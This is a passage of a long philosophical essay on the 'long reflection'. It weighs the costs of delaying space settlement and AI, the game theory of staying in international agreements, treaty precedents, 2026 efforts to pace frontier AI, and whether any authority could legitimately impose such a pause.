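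Bostrom concluded that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years, because galaxies last for billions of years. If people could use them for one billion years, a delay of ten million would lose 1% of the total, and so would one extra percentage point of existential risk.

By that standard, a reflection of 10,000 years seems to lose very little. But in Ord's plan the risk of extinction is already low when the reflection starts, so most of the benefit must come from choosing a better future. While people wait, they also face natural risks, such as volcanoes and asteroids. In *The Precipice*, Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from natural causes at about one in 10,000 per century. Over 10,000 years that comes to about 1%, a thousand times the 0.001% lost to the delay. Better technology could remove much of this danger,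 and so could living around several stars, which the regime would forbid.

The calculation looks very different to someone who cares mainly about people who already exist. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) considers that perspective. The paper is about when to launch AI far beyond human ability, not about the long reflection, but it shows how much can be lost by waiting. About 170,000 people die every day. Bostrom assumes that people alive now have 40 years left on average, and that medicine developed by such an AI could raise this to 1,400. If the launch has a probability *x* of killing everyone, it raises life expectancy when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which means *x* is below about 97%.

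That figure comes from comparing an immediate launch with never launching. If waiting can make the launch safer, Bostrom finds that some delay is often worthwhile, but usually only a few years unless the danger is very high and falls slowly. The delays in his typical cases are all far shorter than the centuries Ord has in mind.

Whether a long reflection would lead to avoidable deaths depends on what the regime delays. A ban on starships would not delay medicine. A cure for ageing is a harder case because it could easily count as irreversible, like the genetic improvements on Ord's list. It would change families, careers and the length of dictatorships, and hardly anyone would give it up. At today's rate, 6.2 billion people die in a century, most of them from age-related causes.

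If the reflection began with the advanced technology in MacAskill's early picture, people might already have the cure. Far fewer people would then die while waiting, but humanity would have made one of the largest changes in its history before it started to reflect.

Moral theories disagree about which of these losses matter:

| View | Stars left unsettled | People who die during the wait |
|---|---|---|
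| Total utilitarian (every possible life counts) | A vast loss, but worth accepting for slightly better odds of a good future | A real loss, but tiny by comparison |
| Person-affecting (only the interests of existing people count) | No loss, unless existing people would benefit | The main cost |
| Prioritarian (benefits to the worst-off count for more) | Depends on whether possible people count | Worst for the poor and the sick |
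| "Full cup" (about 70 years is a full life) | Depends on whether possible people count | A serious loss mainly when people die young |
| Discounting (later benefits count for less) | A small loss if settlement is centuries away anyway | Early deaths count for much more than later ones |
| Suffering-focused (reducing suffering comes first) | Possibly a gain, if settlers would spread suffering | The suffering matters more than the lost years |

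Differences in values are large enough to decide how long a delay someone would support. At a discount rate of 3% a year, a benefit 200 years away counts for about 1/370 as much as the same benefit today, so someone using that rate has little reason to sacrifice anything now for wiser choices then. Prioritarians will generally want shorter delays than others who focus on people alive today, because those who are old, ill or poor have less to lose from a gamble and less time to wait. The "full cup" view favours longer delays. Bostrom rejects it, citing a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over in which more than two thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year of life for excellent health.

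The reflection is partly meant to choose among these views, but any decision about how long to wait, or which technologies to delay, already gives some views more weight than others. Suppose a regime holds back a cure for ageing for 200 years because its founders count all possible future people. At today's rate, about 12 billion people would die in that time, many of them from ageing. If people then concluded that the founders should have put existing people first, it would be too late to help those who had died.

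## Would it need a global authority?

Anyone who expects to lose by waiting has a reason to defect, either by leaving the agreement openly or by breaking it in secret while everyone else keeps to it. Writers on the long reflection disagree about whether anything short of a world government could prevent defection.

### Why waiting together is hard

Suppose two powers can each send ships to claim other stars. If both wait, each gets a future it values at 60. If both go, they waste resources and may fight, so each gets only 40. If only one goes, it gets 90 and the other gets 5.

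Both powers would rather wait together than race. But each does better by going, whatever the other does. It gets 90 rather than 60 if the other waits, and 40 rather than 5 if the other goes. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and it can lead to a race that neither power wants.

The more powers an agreement includes, the less likely it is to last. Suppose there are ten, and each has a 0.1% chance of leaving in any year. Each would stay for 1,000 years on average, but the agreement fails as soon as any of them leaves. The chance that all ten stay for 1,000 years is 0.999 to the power of 10,000, or about 0.005%. Half of all such agreements would fail within 70 years. For a 90% chance of lasting 1,000 years, each power's chance of leaving would have to be about 1 in 95,000 per year.

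| Each power's yearly chance of leaving | All ten stay for 100 years | For 1,000 years | For 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 37% | 0.005% | practically zero |
| 1 in 10,000 | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 1 in 95,000 | 99% | 90% | 35% |

The advantage of defecting also grows over time. If the ten start out equal and one grows by 2% a year while the rest don't grow, it will be about seven times as large as each of the others after a century and as large as all nine combined after 111 years.

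The model leaves out a lot. Real powers watch one another, and if they caught the cheat after ten years, it would be only 22% larger than its neighbours, who could still cut off its trade or start growing themselves. A power that left might also come back. Other omissions make the model too optimistic. One departure could frighten others into leaving, and the chance of leaving wouldn't stay constant, because a power has most reason to leave when it sees the debate turning against it. That could happen late in the reflection, when people were nearing an answer.

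### How much people must hold back from

Stocker (2020), in *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, doubts that humanity could sustain a long reflection for 10,000 years. Many people would have to give up immediate gains, and he thinks only authoritarian institutions could make them do so, perhaps under a global government or one dominant power. Hanson similarly concludes that enforcing stasis would take a world government.

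Ord wants only enough binding rules to stop people in one or two countries from endangering everyone. MacAskill, in his Forethought essay on improving the future, accepts that countries trying to slow down AI would face a prisoner's dilemma, but points out that they would play it repeatedly. The United States could pledge to limit the new power generation it builds each year, and keep its word. China could then do the same, and each could see whether the other had complied.

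With the payoffs above, a power that cheats gains 30 in the round when it cheats and loses 20 in every later round, because its rival stops waiting too. Cheating therefore leaves it worse off unless it values each round at less than 60% of the one before. The two powers don't need an authority above them to punish cheating, since a power that cheats loses the other's restraint.

But this works only if the victim can still respond. If economies can double every six months, a party that cheats unnoticed for two years will be 16 times larger than a rival that stood still. One of MacAskill's reasons for pessimism is the temptation to leap ahead unseen, though he expects spying would usually expose a cheat quickly. A probe travelling close to the speed of light is harder to deal with, because the first launch would decide the outcome.

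How much authority a reflection needs depends mostly on what it forbids. If the rules cover only things like power stations and launch sites, ten governments can monitor one another. If they also cover embryo clinics or how many children people have, billions of people could break them, and no government can deter a couple from having a third child by threatening to respond in kind. Somebody would have to police those rules inside every country. Hanson is probably right that a reflection needs a world government if it forbids many acts, and Ord may be right that it doesn't if it forbids only a few.

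### Limits on claiming space

MacAskill's main candidates for a short list concern space. Almost all the resources that anyone will ever use lie outside the solar system, so how people divide them could shape the future permanently. Control of resources within the solar system could determine who makes that division. The Sun gives off more than a billion times as much energy as reaches the Earth, and a country or company that captured much of it could outgrow every rival without using force.

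A treaty could forbid owning certain kinds or quantities of these resources, or require other countries' approval first. Governments could also settle for something weaker, such as the Artemis Accords, a set of non-binding, American-led principles for exploring space. Existing law sets few clear limits. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bars countries from claiming territory in space, but lawyers dispute what private companies may take, and the United States lets its companies keep what they extract. A stricter treaty, the Moon Agreement of 1979, has fewer than 20 members, none of which launches its own astronauts, and Saudi Arabia has withdrawn from it.

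MacAskill thinks diplomats could add a clause on travel beyond the solar system to a new treaty without much resistance, because hardly anyone in power expects such travel soon. But the clause may be hard to enforce. Accelerating a one-kilogram probe to half the speed of light takes at least as much energy as humanity now uses in 12 minutes, which would be hard to hide today, but a society with a billion times as much energy could supply it in under a millionth of a second. The habitats orbiting the Sun that could have satisfied the growing community would also make a secret launch much easier. To enforce the ban, a regime might therefore have to limit what people do within the solar system as well.

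MacAskill would rather encourage restraint with incentives than compel it. He argues that whichever country leads in AI should promise to share the benefits, because a guaranteed 80% of a very large pie is better than an 80% chance of all of it. For most people this is clearly true, since a second galaxy would add little to what they could do with the first. But the expected share is the same either way, so a power that wants to fill as much of the universe as possible with its own way of life has no reason to prefer the guarantee. The offer therefore works best on people with modest ambitions.

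The leader's promise must also be credible. Inspectors could track computer chips and researchers to check that a country wasn't racing, but they couldn't tell whether the winner would still share once nobody could force it to. When Aldred compiled the *Long Reflection Reading List* in 2024, he found no work on exactly this problem.

### The danger of the remedy

The economist Bryan Caplan made a well-known argument against world government in "The Totalitarian Threat" (2008). Totalitarian governments have ended either because foreign armies destroyed them, as in Nazi Germany, or because a dead leader's successors lost faith in the system and loosened it. Freer and richer countries encouraged such loosening by showing rulers and subjects what they were missing. A totalitarian world government would face neither foreign armies nor the example of freer countries, so it could last much longer.

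Caplan guessed that there was a 5% chance of such a government arising within the next thousand years and then lasting for a thousand more. His guess was 0.1% if the number of independent countries didn't fall, and 25% if it fell to one.

These numbers rest on little evidence, since history offers only a handful of totalitarian states and no world government. But they help show how much a world government would have to achieve. Suppose that a lasting tyranny is worth nothing, that a race is almost certain without a world government, and that a world government that stays decent protects the reflection until it succeeds. The world government then has a 75% chance of success, so it is the better choice only if a race would reduce the future's value by more than about a quarter. Someone who expects a race to end in a patchwork of mostly decent societies should prefer the race.

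Caplan's argument has weak points. Foreign rivals also help tyrants, who use them to justify emergency powers, and a world government would have no foreign enemies to blame. The Bolsheviks and the Nazis both took over countries that a world war had badly damaged.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) contains a draft treaty to stop anyone from building AI far beyond human ability until people can do so safely. It acknowledges that the treaty carries some authoritarian risk and that inspections could leak sensitive information, but judges that racing to build such AI is more dangerous. Supporters of a long reflection can't simply use this defence, because Ord's reflection begins only once the risk of extinction is low. They would have to justify a global authority's powers mainly by the hope of a better future.

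Ord could answer that Caplan is describing governments, while his own proposal calls for something more like inspectors. If an international agency inspected only laboratories and launch sites, countries would keep their own armies, schools and newspapers, and people could still see that life was better in neighbouring countries. But to stop the United States or China from launching a ship, the agency would need either more force than they have or allies who would act together whenever it asked. Giving the agency more force would also make Caplan's argument apply to it more.

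MacAskill shares the concern. He thinks that a single project to build superintelligence could gradually become something like a world government, and that even a democracy might turn autocratic once it no longer needed its people's labour. The arrangements he finds most promising spread power, for example across a coalition of democracies or several companies in one leading country.

A single authority would reduce the number of powers that could break the reflection from ten to one. To have a 90% chance of lasting 1,000 years without being overthrown or corrupted, it would need a yearly failure rate of about 1 in 9,500, which is ten times the rate allowed for each of the ten powers. That is still a demanding standard. Zachary Elkins, Tom Ginsburg and James Melton estimated in *The Endurance of National Constitutions* (2009) that a typical constitution lasts 19 years, though replacing a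 constitution is often an improvement.

### What past agreements achieved

The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty gives some idea of how often countries leave. Toda Peace Institute's *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* describes the treaty and its inspection system as institutions for rivals as well as friends. Only North Korea withdrew between 1970 and 2025. That is one withdrawal in very roughly 9,000 years of membership, added up across all members, which is close to the middle row of the table. If each of ten powers left at that rate, the chance of all ten remaining would be almost 90% over a century and one in three over a thousand years.

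That is encouraging for Ord's "centuries", but it leaves out cheating. In the same period, the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency found six countries in breach of their inspection agreements. Counting those as defections raises the rate to about 1 in 1,500 and lowers the chance of a full century to about half. Most members never wanted a bomb, and the treaty allowed the five countries that had tested one before 1967 to keep their weapons. Its record is therefore weak evidence of whether the strongest powers would give up something they badly wanted.

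The Biological Weapons Convention came into force in 1975 and banned the weapons for everyone, but it provided no inspectors to check compliance. The Soviet Union, one of the convention's three official custodians, had already begun to expand a secret weapons programme behind a civilian organisation called Biopreparat. The programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and officials blamed tainted meat. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme only in 1992. Countries later tried to negotiate a verification system, but the talks collapsed in 2001 when the United States rejected the draft, according to the Toda Peace Institute.

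The Soviet Union, one of the convention's custodians, cheated for most of two decades, and its rivals suspected it but couldn't prove it. The convention still outlived the Soviet Union, because the secret weapons never gave the Soviets a lasting advantage. In the ten-power model, the same breach would have ended the agreement. A reflection might survive a breach that gave no lasting advantage, but probably not one that let a power outgrow all the others.

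The restraint on heritable gene editing is closer to what a long reflection would require, since people could pass the edits on to all their descendants. In 2015 the organisers of an international summit called it irresponsible to go ahead with such editing until scientists had settled the safety questions and there was broad agreement in society. Three years later the Chinese scientist He Jiankui revealed that he had edited embryos that became twin girls. Most scientists condemned him, and a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. In 2019, 18 researchers called for a global moratorium of perhaps five years, which each country would adopt voluntarily. Françoise Baylis and colleagues found in 2020 that 75 of the 96 countries with relevant policies prohibited the practice, five of them with possible exceptions.

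None of this required a global authority. Much of the restraint came from national laws and the disapproval of other scientists. But the rest of the world learned about He's experiment only after the twins' birth, when nobody could undo it. The restraint has also meant fairly little sacrifice, because most couples at risk of passing on a genetic disease can have their embryos tested instead. Even so, by 2025 investors had put about $30 million into Preventive, an American company researching whether heritable editing can be made safe.

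### The attempts to slow AI in 2026

Many people in the AI industry think advanced AI might give its owners control of the future. Biological weapons and edited embryos never offered that prospect, so recent efforts to slow AI are a harder test.

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier", a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to control the pace of automated AI development. Willison (2026) counted 1,324 signatures a few days later. Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the signers wanted to be able to slow down if it ever became necessary, but they did not ask for an immediate slowdown.

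Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) likened the companies' position to the game above, and Anthropic has described its own choices in much the same way. In a statement quoted in Constellation Research's *My internal monologue reading Anthropic's big idea posts*, Anthropic said it expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did so too. In remarks quoted in Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, it said this would be hard to arrange because companies can hide the training of an AI system far more easily than governments can hide missile silos, and whoever carries on while others pause could take the lead.

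The letter and the offer are good evidence that many people in a race would prefer everyone to slow down, but also evidence that this preference isn't enough to make everyone do it.

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), proposed three steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Each company would admit outside evaluators, companies in democracies would agree on limits, and democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones while taking the problem of verification seriously. Anthropic committed to the first step, which it could take alone.

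In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) outlined a law that would, among other things, make the leading companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve its successors. Anthropic itself would try a 14-day wait. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the company had also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei called six weeks very substantial in a race where the American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

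Critics thought these delays were far too short. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) assumed that there might be six more generations of models between the start of rapid self-improvement and a decisive level of ability. A 14-day wait for each generation would add up to 84 days.

In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) estimated how much time each measure would gain. A wait of 60 to 90 days would push back the full automation of AI research by about two months, and a wait of 14 days by about two weeks. The six-week training delay would postpone dangerous abilities by only two or three days, because the rest of the company's research would continue. These are the middle values of very uncertain forecasts, but the last one supports, on a small scale, Hanson's point that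 delaying one activity gains little time if people go on with everything around it.

Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so he concludes that the two countries probably need an agreement. They have not reached one, but in September they agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). Within a week, President Trump had rejected calls to work with China on AI safety and announced a voluntary accord with the leaders of six American technology companies (The Star, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*, 2026).

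The Paris Call of 9 November brought in more countries. Its signatories promised common methods for evaluating advanced models and quicker warnings about serious incidents, and the developers among them also promised mechanisms for shutting down their models. *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government of the Netherlands, 2026) lists nine governments and nine companies, while *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) counts six countries and ten companies. Neither count includes the United States, China, Google or Meta, and the signatories did not agree to any shared limits on risk.

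Ten thousand years is about 260,000 times as long as 14 days. AI may be close to the worst case for long restraint, because leads are short and cheating is easy to hide, so it would be unfair to conclude that such restraint is impossible. But Ord's plan can't avoid this case, since existential security comes before the long reflection and probably includes learning to control dangerous AI. If the great powers manage that, they will already have inspectors and some practice in trusting them. They would then have to decide whether to use the same inspection system against acts that threaten nobody's survival.

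Governments can prepare without such an agreement. Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, want democratic governments to build expertise, sources of information and legal powers now, while avoiding heavy regulation, so that they can respond well to whatever AI turns out to be. This lets a government keep its own options open without giving up much, but it wouldn't stop another country from closing them.

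Amodei calls a pause undesirable as well as infeasible, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. A government that thought its rivals must not send the first ships to other stars would likewise refuse to wait unless it could verify that they were waiting too. It might refuse even with verification if it expected the reflection to give its rivals' values a share of the result.

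## Who could authorise it?

If the great powers overcame these suspicions, agreed to wait, and could check that everybody was waiting, they would have shown that a long reflection was feasible. They might also be right that it would lead to a better future. But being feasible and leading to a better future wouldn't give them the right to impose it on people who hadn't agreed.

Philosophers call that right legitimacy. Buchanan and Keohane (2006), in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions*, say that an institution is legitimate when its officials are justified in making rules and penalising people who break them, and the people under the rules have a moral reason to comply that doesn't depend on liking each rule. A club member who promised to follow the rules has such a reason even when one of them is silly. People can also be mistaken about who has the right to rule. A regime that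 ran the world's schools for 300 years could probably convince everyone that it was legitimate even if it wasn't.

The philosopher David Estlund warns in *Democratic Authority* (2008) against inferring authority from expertise. A doctor may know what a patient should eat and still have no right to force the patient to eat it. So even if MacAskill and Ord are correct that humanity should wait, a separate argument is needed to show who may make it wait.

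Legitimacy is easier to achieve than justice, however. Buchanan and Keohane point out that people who disagree about justice would never support the same institution if each insisted on a fully just one, and that without working institutions there would be little progress towards justice. A reflection regime could therefore have flaws and still have the right to rule. Whether it had that right might depend on actual consent, on what all reasonable people could accept, or on how well it performed and to whom it was accountable.

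### Did anyone agree to it?

John Locke argued in his *Second Treatise* (1689) that nobody can come under another's political power without their own consent. By that standard, a reflection regime would need the agreement of more than eight billion people, including infants, who cannot give it. Locke made the standard easier to meet by arguing that anyone who stays in a country and uses its roads has tacitly consented to its laws. David Hume replied in 1748 that this is like saying a man carried aboard a ship asleep consents to the captain's rule because he could jump into the sea. Hume's objection applies even more strongly to a reflection regime, because the regime would cover the whole world and its main rule would stop people from leaving for other stars.

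Governments could consent for their citizens, as they would at MacAskill's constitutional convention. But Buchanan and Keohane deny that a dictatorship can pass on a legitimacy it doesn't have, and they think that requiring every state's agreement would give tyrants a veto. Even a democracy's consent may mean little if refusing would have done it serious harm. Poor democracies join the World Trade Organization partly because staying out would hurt them so much. A small country that turned down MacAskill's convention would lose its say over the allocation of space, while the host went ahead with the most powerful AI in the world.

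A long chain of delegation would also leave voters with almost no control. They elect a parliament, which supports a government, which appoints a delegate, who helps set up an agency, whose inspectors close a launch site. Buchanan and Keohane would normally require the continuing consent of democracies that respect their citizens' rights, but they conclude that this consent isn't sufficient. Countries could renew their consent by reaffirming the founding treaty at intervals.

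### Could all reasonable people accept it?

In *Political Liberalism*, Rawls holds that political power is legitimate when officials use it under a constitution whose essentials all citizens, as reasonable people, could be expected to endorse. He doesn't require their actual consent. Estlund similarly requires a justification that is acceptable from every "qualified" point of view. Such tests suit a long reflection because they can include people who haven't been born yet.

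The answer then depends on who counts as reasonable. For Rawls, reasonable people offer others fair terms and accept that honest, well-informed people will go on disagreeing about religion and the good life. The growing community in the earlier example could meet both conditions. Its members might be certain that God wants the stars filled, understand why their neighbours doubt it, and still object that a thousand-year ban isn't a fair term. Rawls couldn't dismiss them merely for being certain. A regime could exclude their objection by counting only uncertain people as reasonable, but then its claim to universal acceptance would be true by definition.

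Estlund also argues that some refusals don't count. He imagines a flight attendant who starts directing passengers after a crash so that the injured get help. A passenger who refuses to take orders still has a duty to obey, because refusing is wrong. This argument could justify considerable authority during an engineered pandemic. It gives weaker support to a long reflection, which in Ord's plan begins when the emergency is over. An advocate would have to show that refusing to wait in safety is wrong, and people in the growing community sincerely believe that waiting is wrong.

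### Would it perform well and answer for its conduct?

Buchanan and Keohane designed their own standard for bodies such as the World Trade Organization and the UN Security Council. Besides the continuing consent of democracies, they look for:

- **Minimal moral acceptability:** the institution doesn't persist in violating the least controversial human rights, such as physical security, freedom from slavery and subsistence.
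- **Comparative benefit:** it provides goods that people couldn't otherwise get, and no feasible alternative would do much better.
- **Integrity:** its conduct roughly matches its stated procedures and goals. The UN's Oil-for-Food Programme in Iraq did badly here, since more than half the companies in it paid illegal surcharges or kickbacks.
- **Openness to revision:** outsiders can get the information they need to judge it, and can challenge the standards its officials must meet and the choice of who holds them to account.

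An institution doesn't need a perfect score. The more of these qualities it has, the stronger its claim.

A reflection regime could respect basic rights, unless it had to enforce something like the population cap. Comparative benefit is harder to show, because the main benefit would be a better decision thousands of years later, and nobody in year 300 could tell whether the reflection was leading to one. Buchanan and Keohane offer a partial answer to the problem of missing information, which is that outsiders can distrust an institution that hides its records, much as a buyer distrusts a seller who won't let a mechanic inspect a used car. But openness would show only that the regime's officials were honest, not whether the reflection was making a better decision more likely.

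The last requirement fits a long reflection best, because a regime that let people challenge its length, its bans and its choice of judges would be applying its own ideal to itself. But the right people would have to be able to challenge it. The World Bank has long been accountable mainly to its biggest donors, and this can prolong its faults. A reflection regime that had to satisfy only its founding powers would have the same defect.

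This part of the standard isn't neutral either. In a 1975 article, Allen Buchanan defended Rawls by arguing that rational people want the freedom to revise their aims. He and Keohane cite that article when they ask for institutions that people can revise. Kis's conservative, who fears that endless criticism would destroy a tradition, could reject both arguments for that reason.

A more serious limit is that Buchanan and Keohane designed their standard for institutions that generally have no coercive power and need states' consent for major actions. They say the right to use force belongs to a stronger idea of legitimacy, the kind people usually apply to states. An agency of inspectors might meet their standard, but an agency that could stop an American or Chinese launch by force would need to meet a higher one. The obvious candidate is global democracy, which they consider unavailable because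 no worldwide public regularly debates common problems and there is no agreement that such a public should govern itself. A regime's claim to rule would therefore weaken as its enforcement powers grew.

### Trustees whom nobody appointed

MacAskill writes that "we should push" for open-minded values, and Schliesser draws attention to the "we". Schliesser thinks MacAskill or the movement around him presumes to act as humanity's "(partial) legislator" without authority or consent from living people or, if that were possible, from future people.

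MacAskill describes the role more modestly in a passage quoted in *What We Owe the Past*, a critical essay in the journal Logos. He says that people today can't give future people real political power but can act as their trustees. An ordinary trustee, however, is named in a document and can be removed by a court. The unborn can't appoint anybody or complain to a judge, so the comparison explains why the living have duties to them but not why any particular group may give orders on their behalf.

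One reply is that arguing for a policy isn't legislating. Participants in a forum discussion, *There are clear moral objections against pursuing democratically unacceptable policies*, distinguish instituting a policy that the public rejects from trying to persuade the public to accept it. MacAskill wrote a book, which doesn't require a mandate, and Benjamin Lay had no mandate from his fellow Quakers either. This seems to me a good defence of MacAskill, but it can't defend a reflection regime, because the regime would at some point have to enforce its policies.

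Schliesser mentions another possible reply in a footnote. MacAskill may be describing something like a state of nature, where there is no common authority to ask for permission. Somebody would then have to act first. That might excuse whoever proposed an authority, but it wouldn't oblige anyone to obey it.

A separate difficulty is Kukathas's worry, which Schliesser shares, about forcing people to serve ends they find repugnant. A ban on starships would stop the growing community from doing what its faith requires, and taxing its members to pay for the inspectors would make them help enforce it. The regime could exempt them from the taxes, much as many countries exempt pacifists from military service, but not from the ban. Kukathas relies heavily on people's freedom to leave a society whose demands they can't accept, and the ban would stop this community from leaving.

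Schliesser adds that people become indignant when nobody seems to notice their objections. The resistance he expects would weaken an agreement that has to last for centuries, though it wouldn't prove that a regime lacked the right to rule.

### Humanity as one person

Ord's perspective of humanity seems to avoid these disputes by treating all people, past, present and future, as a single agent. In *Why it's time for a new ethical perspective on humanity* (2020), he grants that humanity isn't a coherent agent, since people disagree deeply and compete. But the same is true of companies and countries, and we still talk about their interests and priorities. He wants people to ask what they could achieve together and what responsibilities they share.

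A danger may be well worth preventing for all countries together even if no single country has enough reason to pay to prevent it. Ord compares humanity to an adolescent. A typical species lasts about a million years, and ours is about 200,000 years old, with growing strength, poor impulse control and no guardian.

But a company has a board and voting shares, which settle what the company will do when its owners disagree. Humanity has nothing of the kind, and there may not even be a fact about what it wants. Imagine three groups of equal size:

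| Group | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expansionists | Settle the stars now | Wait and reflect | Never settle |
| Cautious people | Wait and reflect | Never settle | Settle the stars now |
| People who distrust world authorities | Never settle | Settle the stars now | Wait and reflect |

Two of the three groups prefer settling now to waiting, two prefer waiting to never settling, and two prefer never settling to settling now. Each group's preferences are consistent, but the majority's form a cycle, a possibility the Marquis de Condorcet described in 1785. Whoever set the order of the votes could therefore produce any of the three results and present it as humanity's choice.

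Ord's definition assumes this problem away. In a passage quoted on Hanson's blog, Overcoming Bias, Ord takes humanity's point of view to be what all humans would do if they were sufficiently coordinated and had humanity's long-term interest at heart. Better coordination might help people with different aims to bargain, but people disagree about what humanity's long-term interest is, and the long reflection is supposed to find out. The comparison with an adolescent also overlooks that most people who waited during a long reflection would die before it ended, whereas a teenager who waits grows into the adult who benefits.

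None of this defeats Ord's argument about responsibility, because he offers the perspective as an aid to moral thinking, not as a claim to power. But even if humanity should wait, it does not follow that we may speak for humanity.

### Who decides what counts as a danger?

In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2021) made a related complaint about the study of existential risk as a whole. They argue that most of the influential work rests on three uncommon beliefs: that people should use technology to move beyond their present biology, that the best future has the most total wellbeing, and that the very long run matters overwhelmingly. Their revised version (2024) cites a survey in which under a quarter of philosophers were consequentialists of any sort, and a survey of a transhumanist association in which 90% of the 760 respondents were men.

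They accept that a view can be unrepresentative and true. They object to a small group both defining the dangers and recommending the remedies. Bostrom's original definition of existential catastrophe would include a billion years of fair and sustainable life without major technological progress. Bostrom has also discussed making everyone wear cameras and microphones, in case some invention lets individuals destroy civilisation. Someone who would be content without that progress might well consider the surveillance, rather than the stagnation, a catastrophe.

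Cremer and Kemp object that Ord's plan requires people to know what they are protecting before they have held the discussion meant to tell them. Ord leaves it to the long reflection to work out what humanity's potential is, but the reflection can begin only when catastrophes that would destroy that potential have become very unlikely. Cremer and Kemp concede that nearly everyone would want to prevent an asteroid strike or a nuclear winter, whatever humanity's potential turns out to be. This answers the objection for extinction but not for dystopia, since a world of contented believers under a permanent theocracy would be a disaster to some people and a success to others.

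They propose that assemblies of ordinary citizens should deliberate on policies to reduce these risks, and that a wider public should then approve them. They argue partly that diverse groups make better decisions, citing a mathematical model by the economists Lu Hong and Scott Page. In that model, though, all the problem-solvers agree on what makes one solution better than another. That assumption is reasonable when the question is how a virus spreads, but not when it is what galaxies should be used for.

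Critics have also asked who would take part. A commenter on Cremer's forum post *Democratising Risk—or how EA deals with critics* complained that the paper it discusses never mentions how hard it is to include future generations in a democratic process. If being unrepresentative is a fault, an assembly of living people shares it, because it excludes future generations.

Porter and Gibbons, in *Existential Risk and Equal Political Liberty*, doubt that democracy is always best at reducing existential risk. One vote hardly ever changes a result, so most voters have little reason to study complicated dangers, and politicians gain more from benefits that voters can see before the next election. Porter and Gibbons don't claim to know of a better system, but they would allow experiments with some undemocratic ones. Even if such an experiment produced good results, its rulers would still need a right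 to rule. Unlike a seminar in Oxford, Cremer and Kemp's assemblies at least offer people an equal chance of a place.

### Binding people who can't agree

If the world's population stayed at eight billion and people lived for 80 years, about 100 million would be born each year. Suppose every person alive at the start agreed to a long reflection. They would make up 44% of everyone who ever lived under it if it lasted a century, 7% if it lasted 1,000 years, and less than 1% if it lasted 10,000.

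Advocates can reply that every constitution binds people who never agreed to it, a fact that troubled Thomas Jefferson. Schmidt and Barrett (2023), in *Longtermist Political Philosophy*, note that many former colonies still struggle with institutions their colonisers left behind. Doing nothing also binds people without their agreement. A generation that allowed a race to settle space would bind its descendants more tightly than one that banned it, because a later parliament could repeal the ban but couldn't recall the ships.

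The reply greatly weakens the objection by showing how general it is. If missing consent from the unborn were enough to condemn a policy, it would condemn every policy with lasting effects, including the decision to have no policy. But the problem can still be worse in some cases than in others. A constitution usually gives the people it binds something in return, such as courts and civil peace. A long reflection would burden people living in its 500th year mainly for the sake of those who would live after it ended.

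Under Rawls's test for burdens of this sort, Porter and Gibbons explain, people behind a veil of ignorance must choose principles that they would want all earlier generations to have followed. They don't know which generation they belong to. If humanity survived for a billion years after a 10,000-year reflection, only about one generation in 100,000 would have had to wait. Someone deciding by probability would choose the wait.

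Rawls didn't want people behind the veil of ignorance to gamble on probabilities, because the losers could lose too much. He thought each generation must save for the next until just institutions were secure, after which it had no duty to make its successors richer still. That would support Ord's first phase, existential security, much better than his second, the long reflection. The weaker support for the second phase would matter less if waiting deprived people of very little, which might be true of a ban on starships but not of a ban on a cure for ageing.

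### Choosing how to choose

People might agree that a fair procedure could authorise a long reflection but still be unable to choose the procedure, because they would need another procedure to choose it. MacAskill's delegates, for example, might disagree about whether each country should have one vote or votes in proportion to its population. Fewer than 40 of the UN's 193 members have more people than the average member, but they hold about four fifths of the world's population. Small countries would win if the delegates settled the matter with one vote per country, and large countries would win if they settled it by population, so the delegates would keep whichever rule they used to decide.

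The economists Salvador Barberà and Matthew Jackson (2004) call a voting rule self-stable if it would survive a vote held under that same rule. Both rules here would survive, so self-stability gives no reason to prefer one over the other.

In *The Social Contract* (1762), Jean-Jacques Rousseau described a similar circularity in the founding of any state. People need good laws to become good citizens, but they wouldn't adopt such laws unless they were good citizens already. His solution was a wise lawgiver who drafts the constitution but has no power to command. MacAskill plays a similar part as an author. This solution works only if people can recognise such wisdom and will trust it before the reflection has taught them how.

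Unanimity is another stopping point. The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock argued in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962) that people could unanimously adopt rules under which later decisions need fewer votes. Nobody could complain that others had imposed the rules. But unanimity gives an advantage to anyone who is happy for the talks to fail, including a power that expects to win the race to settle space. Requiring unanimity therefore means accepting the existing distribution of power as a starting point for bargaining.

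In *The Concept of Law* (1961), the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart argued that a legal system rests on a basic rule that no further law makes valid. The search for a higher authority therefore ends with the fact that officials accept this rule in practice. Delegates could follow this approach by using whatever procedures the United Nations already has. Those procedures give five countries a veto in the Security Council because they were on the winning side of the Second World War, and Hart never claimed that officials' acceptance of a rule makes it just.

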